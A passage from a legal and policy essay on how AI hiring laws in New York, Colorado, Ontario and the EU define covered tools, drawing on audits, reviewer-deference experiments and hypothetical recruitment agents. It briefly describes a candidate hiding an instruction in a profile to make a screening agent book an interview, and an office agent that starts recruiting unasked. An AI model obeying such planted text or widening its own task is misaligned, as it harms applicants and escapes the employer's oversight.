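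Those reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. More than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The gap overstates the number of missing reports, since software that only stores applications is not an AEDT and some of these companies may not hire in New York. It still seems unlikely that only 2 per cent of them use an AEDT.

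The search also showed that published audits can disappear quickly. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier one. Another report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it. The city keeps no public register of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws like this one include a central register.

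A register of audits would not resolve null compliance by itself, because an employer that thinks its tool is outside the law would have nothing to file. The EU AI Act comes closer, because a provider that claims the Article 6(3) filter has to register the system, which lets the public distinguish a claimed exemption from a missing filing. But a provider that thinks its product is not a listed use does not have to register it.

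In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to its 311 hotline never reached DCWP, the department that enforces the law.

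The department had also checked 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff went through the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Those 17 problems concern employers that had published something. According to DLA Piper, the exercise could not have caught an employer that wrongly classified its tool and published nothing. That employer's applicants are also unlikely to complain, since they receive no notice. The researchers knew of no complaints to the department when *Null Compliance* appeared.

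The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its most useful commitment for determining coverage is to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work can see whether anybody opens the low-scoring files. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement and perhaps higher penalties, though law firms have a commercial interest in warning clients about enforcement.

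### Avoidance and over-disclosure

When a law covers only tools that have enough influence on a decision, an employer can avoid it by changing how it hires or how it describes its hiring. The Cornell researchers found some of both. One employer told them that it uses AEDTs elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Others posted statements that they do not rely *solely* on these tools. Such a statement does not take a tool outside the law, because relying solely on the output is only one of three ways a tool can meet New York's definition.

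The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can properly consider themselves outside the New York law if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. It calls this a loophole that bills in the state legislature would close. The advice is slightly too generous, because a tool's score can carry more weight than any other single criterion even when human judgments together make up most of the total.

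Dobson (2026) reports in *'AI can't replace judgment'* that lawyers in Canada urge employers to use AI to supplement human judgment, not replace it. That is sensible advice on discrimination and privacy, but following it does not exempt employers from Ontario's posting rule, which applies to AI that assesses applicants no matter who decides.

Vendors such as ADP and Workday make a similar argument when they stress that the customer decides. These statements show how vendors want their products classified, not how recruiters use them. Nobody seems to have published a count of employers that added a reviewer or cut a score's weight to stay outside a law. Anyone who tried would run into null compliance again, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that has put people in charge from one that has only rewritten its policy.

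Some employers disclose more than they have to. *Null Compliance* describes one that published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. A cautious employer may do this because a fine seems worse than a needless audit, or because openness is good for its reputation. Auditors also gain by selling audits to companies that do not need them. The 18 published audits are therefore not an exact count of covered employers.

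Ontario's rule makes over-disclosure even easier, because one sentence satisfies it. *Ontario* (Wilson, 2026), a trade magazine article from July, reports that the share of job postings in the province that mention AI has tripled. The increase is consistent with employers adding the disclosure sentence, but postings also mention AI as a required skill, so a count of mentions does not measure disclosure. Even a count of disclosures alone would not show how many were unnecessary, because an employer that scores every applicant can publish the same sentence as one that is only being careful.

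### Do reviewers follow the software's recommendations?

Most of these laws reduce or remove duties when a competent human reviewer is involved. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how reviewers behave after seeing the software's output.

The most detailed experiment on this in hiring comes from the University of Washington and Indiana University. Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited participants online in the United States and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Each participant read a job description and five fictional résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Based on their names and membership of student or ethnic organisations, two of the candidates appeared to be white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

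The researchers had tested the work histories on other people and chosen the four most similar in quality for each job, so race was the only systematic difference between the qualified candidates. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased or completely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such résumés.

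Each valid choice of three contained either two white candidates or one. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| Simulated recommendations | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 74% | 75% |
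| Always favouring white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favouring the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever racial group it favoured. They resisted slightly only when the bias was total. Participants who considered the recommendations poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

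The design probably exaggerates how far recruiters would defer to the software. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. In a real pool, the software will sometimes recommend someone who is clearly worse. The participants also had no stake in who got the job, and few of them were recruiters. On the other hand, they had about a minute for each qualified résumé, which is more time than a recruiter has when clearing 400 applications in two hours.

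*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times. In the hiring version, the applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task, and participants earned more if the person they chose had done well at it.

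One group of professionals decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because professionals also overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

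One summary of the project (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reported that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Another (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one, which leaves open how often they followed either. Both can be true if the professionals gave little weight to either system. That would make them much less deferential than the Washington participants, perhaps because the professionals had money at stake and could see how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade. But they were no better at telling good advice from bad, which is the ability that justifies having a reviewer.

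Evidence from real hiring is thinner. A Taiwanese news report, *加拿大人資AI工具加速部署 監管與效能落差成隱憂* (林, 2026), describes a case study of a matching tool that rated 97 per cent of applicants a low fit. Seventy per cent of the people interviewed came from that group, so a low rating did not rule applicants out. The other 3 per cent of applicants supplied 30 per cent of the interviewees, which made them about fourteen times as likely to get an interview. The recruiters may have been following the ratings, or they may have picked out the same strong résumés on their own.

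A reviewer's record of disagreeing with a tool is hard to interpret. Colorado's adopted rules treat a decision inconsistent with the output as one kind of evidence that the output had no material influence. The company in the case study could point to many such decisions, even though its tool's ratings very strongly predicted who got an interview.

Human reviewers can also be right to agree with an AI. *Better Together (2025)* reports two hiring experiments that compared finalists chosen using information from AI interviews with finalists chosen using résumé screening alone. The first group passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. Recruiters who go against good advice to prove their independence would make worse choices, so a law that rewards disagreement for its own sake could harm both employers and applicants.

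### What the legal tests would make of these reviewers

The Washington participants would meet many of the laws' requirements for a human reviewer. They could read every résumé, they had full authority to choose, and they didn't have to follow the software. They might fall short on training and time, since nobody taught them how to interpret the recommendations. With an hour's training and ten minutes per résumé, they would resemble the reviewers described in California's privacy rules, but nobody has shown that this would have stopped them from copying the bias in the recommendations.

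The experiment also confirms the weakness of the test in Colorado's August draft, which asked whether the other information is consistent with the outcome. Any of the four qualified candidates was a defensible choice, so the software's influence was visible only in the pattern across hundreds of choices. An employer or regulator that examined one rejection at a time would find nothing wrong.

The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, has a more demanding definition, under which oversight is effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. Neither experiment supports the assumption that reviewers will achieve this without help. The definition works better as a goal for employers than as a legal test of coverage, because employers would have to measure outcomes before they knew whether the law applied.

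A coverage test could instead compare recruiters' choices before and after they see the software's recommendation, as the experiment did with its participants. Recruiters would record a choice first, and the employer would count how often they then changed it. That count would show the software's influence much better than the reviewer's job title does, but recruiters would have to do the work that the software was meant to save them.

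In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) draw on the Washington results to call for more impact assessments and for regulation that covers both unintentional and deliberate harm to people's autonomy. The software affects the judgment of recruiters as well as applicants, but none of the coverage definitions is designed to protect recruiters.

### What recruiters believe about their own control

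If software influences people without their noticing, an employer can't classify its tool only by asking the recruiters. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews conducted between September and December 2025 with 22 people who hire or recruit in the United States. Nearly all believed they controlled hiring decisions, but their descriptions of their own work often contradicted this.

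One recruiter described her screening software as "basically like a filter" and said she did not need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another, who uses an AI agent to screen applicants, said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 per cent it approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the software only did what she told it. Going by these descriptions, a score or classification that removes people unseen would probably meet New York's first test. But if an employer's lawyer asked either woman whether AI makes decisions in her team, she would probably say no.

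The software also affected hiring before anybody applied. A director of recruitment said that his company did not use AI for "real decisions", but his team used it to turn a conversation with the hiring manager into interview questions and a scoring rubric. Once, the software added an item that did not belong, nobody noticed, and the team ranked candidates on it. Most of the definitions would not cover a rubric, because it is not an output about a particular person. The EU's draft guidelines might, since they treat a tool that decides which qualifications a job requires as high-risk.

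Not everyone deferred to AI. One interviewee did not trust it to screen at all, and another did not want it used in interviews. The sample is small and self-selected. The researchers approached 560 people on LinkedIn to get 19 of their 22 interviews, and they spoke only to people who already used generative AI in hiring. The interviews therefore can't show how common these habits are, but they show that a recruiter's sincere claim to be in charge is weak evidence about how much AI influences their decisions.

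### Summaries without a score

The software in the Washington experiment recommended candidates. The evidence is weaker on whether a plain summary influences reviewers' judgments as much as a recommendation does.

Recruiters can rely heavily on summaries of job interviews. One recruiter interviewed uses a note-taker to transcribe them and summarise the answers, then puts the summary in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcript is available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. A hiring manager who doesn't read it knows only what the software included in the summary.

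Small differences in wording affect how people read a summary. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences (2025)*, evaluators with hiring expertise compared pairs of AI-written summaries of the same candidate. The two versions differed in one respect, such as whether they gave figures for the candidate's achievements or covered only professional experience. The evaluators could not see the résumés, and they generally had clear preferences between the versions. The summaries contained no score or recommendation. The evaluators did not have to choose between candidates, so their preferences do not show that the wording would change whom they chose.

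*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) simulates that last step with a second language model. One model summarised résumés, and another scored each candidate from the summary alone, with a 9 or 10 earning an interview. The researchers gave the applicants names that suggested different demographic groups. When the first model had the names, the highest and lowest group interview rates differed by 5.2 percentage points. When the researchers added the names after the summaries were written, the gap was 2 points. Most of the gap therefore came from how the first model described applicants, although its summaries recommended nobody.

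*Bias in the Tails (2026)* gives examples of such differences. Two summaries for the same senior scientist job, written under names from different demographic groups, both ended by explaining how well the candidate's background suited the role. The one that mentioned project management and system implementation scored 0.97 on the paper's measure of how much agency the language gives a candidate, while the one that mentioned user consultation scored 0.06. A busy recruiter would probably not notice the difference.

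Simulations like these can't establish how people behave. A language model that reads only a summary and applies a fixed cut-off is more consistent than a recruiter and can't check the résumé. Recruiters might even out small differences in wording, or they might amplify them when they are tired. The safest conclusion is that summaries can carry a bias into a decision without containing a score. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is on recruiters.

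### Exempting "summarise" while covering "recommend"

Colorado's exemption for summarising, and New York's probable one, rest on the assumption that the person who reads a summary makes the judgement. The evidence suggests that this is true only if the person also looks at the original. The Washington participants followed recommendations that they could have checked against the résumés in front of them. A recruiter who reads only summaries can't notice what the software left out.

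There are good reasons for some exemption. If the laws covered any text that might shift a judgment, they would cover translation, transcription and much ordinary office software. Human assistants also leave things out when they brief a manager. The evidence that recommendations sway people is considerably stronger than the evidence that summaries do, so it is reasonable to put heavier duties on recommendations.

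The two kinds of output also suit different duties. New York's audit compares how often a tool selects people from each group, but a tool that only writes text has no selection rate. Surati and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AI-written rubrics and interview questions. A vendor could still test a summariser by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the results, as in the simulations, but an audit law would have to require that test specifically. A duty to give notice avoids this problem because applicants can understand "software summarised your application" without statistics.

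A legislature that wanted to keep the exemption could limit it to cases where the person deciding also opens the application. In the warehouse example, the law would then apply to an employer whose recruiter chose ten people from 400 summaries, but not to one whose recruiter used the summaries to decide which files to read first and then read them all. Applicant tracking systems often record when someone opens a file, so the employer would usually have evidence of whether the recruiter did. Recruiters could get around this condition by opening each file for a second, so the exemption would also need Colorado's requirement of "the time reasonably necessary."

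## Whether the definitions hold when AI systems act on their own

In the examples so far, software produced a score or a summary, and a person or a formula then used it. An AI agent can do both. Suppose the employer from the warehouse example, instead of advertising the supervisor post, tells an agent to find 20 people to interview. The agent searches 5,000 professional profiles, messages 300 people and holds chat interviews with the 120 who reply. It books 20 of them to meet a manager and closes the other 100 files. It never shows anyone a score, and the manager learns who the candidates are when the appointments appear in the calendar.

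*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists recruitment among the most common uses of agents, with tasks such as screening CVs, chatting with candidates and drafting rejection emails. The coverage definitions fit such an agent unevenly because most of them depend on at least one of four things: an output separate from the decision, an identifiable moment of decision, a person who reads the output, or a purpose set in advance.

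### An action instead of a score

The agent displays no score, tag or ranking, but it has sorted 120 people into "book" and "close". That classification is a simplified output under New York's rules. Nothing else determined who got an appointment, so the agent probably meets New York's first test, which is whether the employer relies solely on the output. A vendor could argue that an employer cannot rely on an output it never saw, but that would exempt fully automatic tools from a law that expressly covers tools that replace human discretion.

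An auditor would not need a score either. Suppose 80 of the 120 people were men and 40 were women, and the agent booked 14 men and 6 women. The selection rates are 17.5 and 15 per cent, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.86. Ratios below 0.8 usually raise suspicion. Suppose also that women owned half of the 5,000 profiles, and that the agent messaged 200 men and 100 women. Women were then half as likely as men to get a message. The audit would not show this, because New York's law does not cover contacting potential candidates. Among everyone with a profile, women were 43 per cent as likely as men to get an appointment. An employer could widen this gap by letting the agent do more of its selection before contacting anyone.

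It is also harder to tell who has applied. New York protects people who have applied for a specific position. If the employer treats the chat as the application, all 120 people are candidates. If the employer sends an application form only to the 20 people it wants to meet, it can argue that the other 100 never applied.

Ontario's rule does not apply. The agent screens, assesses and selects people, but the rule requires employers to add a line to their public job postings, and this employer never published one.

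Colorado's wording fits better because the General Assembly defined a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person. Closing a file can therefore count even if the employer would not call it a decision. But the definition of ADMT leaves out actions. It refers to output that someone uses to make, guide or assist "a decision, judgment, or determination". A vendor could argue that a command to close a file is an action, not information used in a determination. That argument should fail, because closing the file settles that the person will not get an interview, but the legislature could easily add "action" to the definition.

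### Which step is the decision?

The agent chose whom to message, what to ask, which answers were good enough and when to stop. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* gives the example of an instruction to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. That one prompt can set off a chain of system queries and messages with no human decision at any step.

When an agent works this way, an employer can describe each step as too minor to matter. Suppose the hiring agent stops once it has booked 20 people, and a woman replies on the third day, after it has stopped. Her file is closed however good her answers are, even though the agent never judged her unsuitable.

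As with Colorado's circular definitions, the solution is for a lawyer to start from the outcome and work backwards. Here the applicant got no interview, and software made every choice between the employer's instruction and the closed file, so the lawyer does not have to pick out one step as the decision.

The order of the steps still matters for notice, which must come before the software affects anyone. Colorado allows employers to post a prominent public notice near the point where they interact with the person, and the obvious place to link to it is the agent's first message, but the 4,700 people the agent passed over never have that interaction.

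Explaining the outcome is harder too. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance that Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) issued in February 2026, warns that a small variation, such as a delayed response from another system, can change an agent's whole plan. If the employer ran the agent again, the agent might book a different 20 people. The AEPD attributes this to poor control over the particular system and does not consider it inevitable. The variation should not affect coverage, because an outcome that depends on chance inside the software still comes from the software. But an employer that must give a rejected person the principal reasons may not have any that would hold on a second run.

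### When nobody reads the output

Laws that depend on whether a person made the decision are the easiest to apply to a fully autonomous agent. No person took part in closing the 100 files, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies and the agent is ADMT under California's privacy rules. In Colorado, the 100 people are in the same position as the 250 applicants below the cut-off, so the statute's own definition should apply even if the presumption does not.

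Article 22 covers only some of what an agent does. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events for employees and sends them summaries based on interests they have declared. This does not involve a decision with a significant effect, whereas excluding someone from a job opportunity does.

Classification becomes difficult when the employer adds some human involvement. The AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice made by the organisation using it, and lists four arrangements. The table's other two columns apply these arrangements to the warehouse job.

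| Arrangement | In the warehouse example | Likely result for a rejected person under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes and the human operates | The agent suggests 20 names, and a recruiter reads the chats and closes the files | A person decided, if the recruiter really considered that file |
| The agent and the human collaborate | The recruiter takes over chats that the agent flags as difficult | Depends on who handled that person's chat |
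| The agent operates and the human is consulted or approves | The agent asks the recruiter to approve 100 closures | Solely automated if the approval is a token |
| The agent operates and the human observes | The recruiter watches a log of closures | Solely automated |

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the UK regulator's report on agentic AI, describes current products that let people watch an agent in real time as it uses a browser. But a recruiter who reads a log of closures is too late to meet the ICO's test for recruitment. The ICO also warns that agents take so many actions that people may have fewer chances to intervene meaningfully, and that organisations may come to rely on supervisor agents. Those supervisors are software, so they cannot supply the human involvement the law requires.

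The AEPD recommends a minimum standard, the "Rule of 2", under which an agent should have human supervision if it can process input that the organisation does not control, reach sensitive information and act automatically. The warehouse agent can do all three, since it reads messages from strangers, opens their files and closes them. A candidate could hide an instruction in a profile telling the agent to book an interview. To follow the rule, the employer would have to remove one ability or have a person supervise the agent's actions, and proper supervision could also take the closures outside Article 22.

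Colorado gives people a right to a human review after a rejection. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. Here the primary evidence is the chat transcript, but the principal factors may be recorded only in the agent's log, so an employer whose agent keeps no log may be unable to provide the review.

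### A purpose that nobody fixed in advance

The EU AI Act's definitions hold for an agent used only for recruitment. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, classification depends on the field in which a company uses an agent, not on its architecture. An agent that screens CVs, or schedules interviews according to applicants' attributes, falls under the Act's high-risk entry for recruitment however its provider describes the technology. An agent of the same design that summarises meeting notes is not high-risk. The recruitment agent is covered even if it shows no score or nobody reads the score.

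The classification is less certain if the employer gives the same job to a general-purpose office agent. DLA Piper (2026) thinks the Commission's draft guidelines effectively presume that such products have high-risk purposes, and that providers may struggle to rebut this because many providers mention recruitment in their marketing. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, companies that build agent platforms can either exclude hiring and other listed uses by contract and by technical means, or build to the strictest standard that the foreseeable uses would require. A technical exclusion might make the agent refuse recruitment tasks or prevent it from connecting to an applicant database.

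An agent can also start recruiting without anyone asking it to. Suppose a manager tells the office agent to reduce overtime at the warehouse. The agent concludes that the site needs another supervisor and starts messaging candidates. The provider may have excluded hiring from the agent's intended uses. It is unclear whether setting this goal changes the system's intended purpose, which would give the employer a provider's duties under Article 25.

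The ICO warns that agents may find uses for personal information that their developers did not anticipate, and that organisations may respond by defining their purposes too broadly. In the overtime case, it is probably fairest to hold the employer responsible, because the employer decided what the agent could access, and the agent could not have contacted anyone without access to a messaging account.

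### Linked components in the EU draft guidelines

A recruitment agent usually has several parts, such as a profile search, a chat interviewer and a calendar tool. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines treats linked parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. It also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A scheduling tool is exempt on its own, but the warehouse agent's booking function would lose that exemption under this paragraph.

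Paragraph 76 exempts procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed or structure the outputs that influence a case. A company calendar that staff use for every kind of meeting would qualify, even if the agent writes appointments into it, but a booking function that offers the first slots to the people with the best answers would not.

Paragraph 90 is hard to reconcile with this exception. It denies the filter to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about material influence. Read literally, it excludes any system that is part of an agent, however separable that system is. The paragraph also refers back to paragraph 72, which deals with the evaluation of natural persons, but presumably means paragraph 75. The sensible reading is that paragraph 90 only restates paragraph 75 and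 that the exception survives. The Commission should make this clear in the final version, or companies will not know whether connecting scheduling software to a recruitment agent makes the software high-risk.

The combined-system rule also leaves open who the provider is. If the employer buys the profile search from one vendor and the chat interviewer from another, then connects them with its own agent, the employer probably has a provider's duties because it built the combined system. The vendors may owe it help as suppliers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many-hands problem": knowledge and control are spread among several companies, and none of them can see the whole system.

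### Colorado's exemptions for assistants and chatbots

Colorado exempts tools that an individual uses solely for tasks such as summarising, drafting or routing. The warehouse agent does not qualify, because it interviews people and closes their files. It also works without an individual directing each step, although the manager who typed the instruction might count as its user. A simpler agent that only drafts messages for a recruiter to check and send could be exempt. Byte Back observes that three of the Act's sixteen excluded technologies presume human involvement, so they fit poorly with software that companies buy to work unattended.

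Another exemption covers technology that talks with consumers in ordinary language to give them information, make referrals or recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. It has two conditions:

- nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision
- an acceptable use policy prohibits using its generated content in such a decision

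The warehouse agent talks in ordinary language, but the employer configured it to choose interviewees, so it fails the condition about intention. Its chats are also meant mainly to collect information rather than provide it.

The exemption is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot with a suitable policy if a recruiter ignores that policy. The Act requires a policy but does not mention compliance with it. However, the condition about intention refers to "a person", which is not limited to the provider, so a recruiter who means to use the chatbot for hiring probably ends the exemption for that use. If only the provider's intention counted, a clause in the provider's terms would protect every employer whose staff ignored it.

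Someone rejected by a general agent that an employer has adapted for hiring could find out less than someone rejected by a product built for recruitment. A provider owes an employer documentation only if someone has, for example, marketed, configured or sold the technology to influence consequential decisions. An employer that adapts a general agent for its own hiring is not a developer if it does not make the system available to anyone else, so there may be no company with a duty to write the documentation. After a rejection, the employer has to disclose details such as the system's version and data sources only to the extent that a developer has supplied them.

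Colorado also excludes "search" from consequential decisions, and a vendor might argue that this exclusion covers the agent's search through 5,000 profiles. The word appears beside advertising, marketing and content moderation, so the legislature more likely meant search engines. It is less clear whether a court would treat passing over 4,700 strangers as making a decision about each of them.

### Would a different trigger work better?

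Regulators have mostly argued that existing law can deal with agents. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the AEPD's view that new technology does not by itself disrupt data protection concepts. An agent may carry out the processing, but the organisation that deploys it and sets its purposes is still responsible. The ICO also says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations cannot pass the blame to them.

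This position is right about responsibility, but an employer can be clearly responsible for an agent and still not know whether a particular duty applies to it. The warehouse example partly supports the regulators on coverage. The agent screens, assesses and selects people in the same sense as a human recruiter, so the functional verbs still describe what it does. The words around the verbs, such as "applicant", "posting" and "reviewed", are the parts of the definitions that fail. Legislatures could fix those without giving up the verbs.

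Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic problem, at least under the EU AI Act. They argue that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, which can change after the provider has classified it. The risks can then rise while the provider's obligations stay the same. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity that the draft guidelines bring to general-purpose systems, but they still consider classification by intended use unsuitable for agents.

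The criticism has little force against a dedicated recruitment agent, which is high-risk from the start, but it is much stronger for the office agent. The office agent becomes riskier for job seekers when the IT department connects it to the applicant database, and its provider may never know about the connection.

Gardhouse and colleagues would pay more attention to tools, permissions and interfaces, and to the areas of law that already govern them, such as contract and tort. They leave the details to later work. One version for hiring would apply a duty whenever software can change an application's status without approval. An employer could check this in the software's settings before using it, and an inspector could check it afterwards. The test would cover the warehouse agent, the office agent that ended up doing recruitment work and the automatic cut-off of 50.

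But a permissions test would miss a ranked list or a résumé summary, because neither needs permission to do anything, and either can determine who gets an interview. An employer could also escape the test by having someone click to confirm each closure. The test could therefore supplement the verbs but not replace them.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that companies classify each action by its field, business process and type of decision, then decide while the agent is running how much oversight the action needs. Closing the file of someone who lacks a compulsory licence might need less oversight than closing one after an ambiguous answer. This could help employers comply with a law but not determine whether it applies, because each action takes its legal category from the broader classification it falls under.

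Another option is to look only at the effect on people. The European Commission's draft already partly does this for worker management, where "decision" means any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects the worker's contractual position or work. Under that reading, permanently suspending a delivery driver's account can amount to termination. In recruitment, the same reading would cover the 100 closed files without the need to identify an output or a reader.

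A law that uses an effects test still needs verbs that describe what the software does. A human recruiter who closes a file has the same effect on the person as software that closes it, so a law about AI must specify how the software contributed. This again requires a phrase like "materially influence". The employer also can't know the effects when it has to give notice.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act as basing their heavier duties on the developer's characteristics instead of the technology. That avoids having to predict how people will use an agent, but both laws are limited to large developers, so they may miss capable agents from smaller companies. In the warehouse example, they would not cover an agent made entirely by a ten-person recruitment start-up. Even if a large developer supplied the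 model, neither law would give the 100 rejected people a notice or an explanation. Company size may be a reasonable trigger for rules about the most advanced models, but it is a poor way to identify job seekers affected by software.

### Changes that agents did not cause

These laws have been unstable mainly for reasons unrelated to AI agents. Colorado repealed its law during the first challenge to a state AI law that the US Justice Department had joined, according to the National Law Review (2026). The later dispute over Colorado's rules was about scores and human reviewers, and the EU delayed its rules because standards and authorities were missing.

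So far, AI agents have had more effect on guidance than on statutes. The clearest examples are the draft EU paragraphs on linked components and the AEPD's document. The ICO found in its report that the design of an agentic system, including the data and tools it can use, affects how data protection law applies.

When a law changes, an employer can read the new text and classify its tools again. But an AI agent can change while the law stays the same. For example, a recruiter who connects a chatbot to the applicant database can bring the chatbot under a law that did not previously cover it. The employer's classification record should therefore list what each agent can read, send and change, and who is allowed to extend those permissions.
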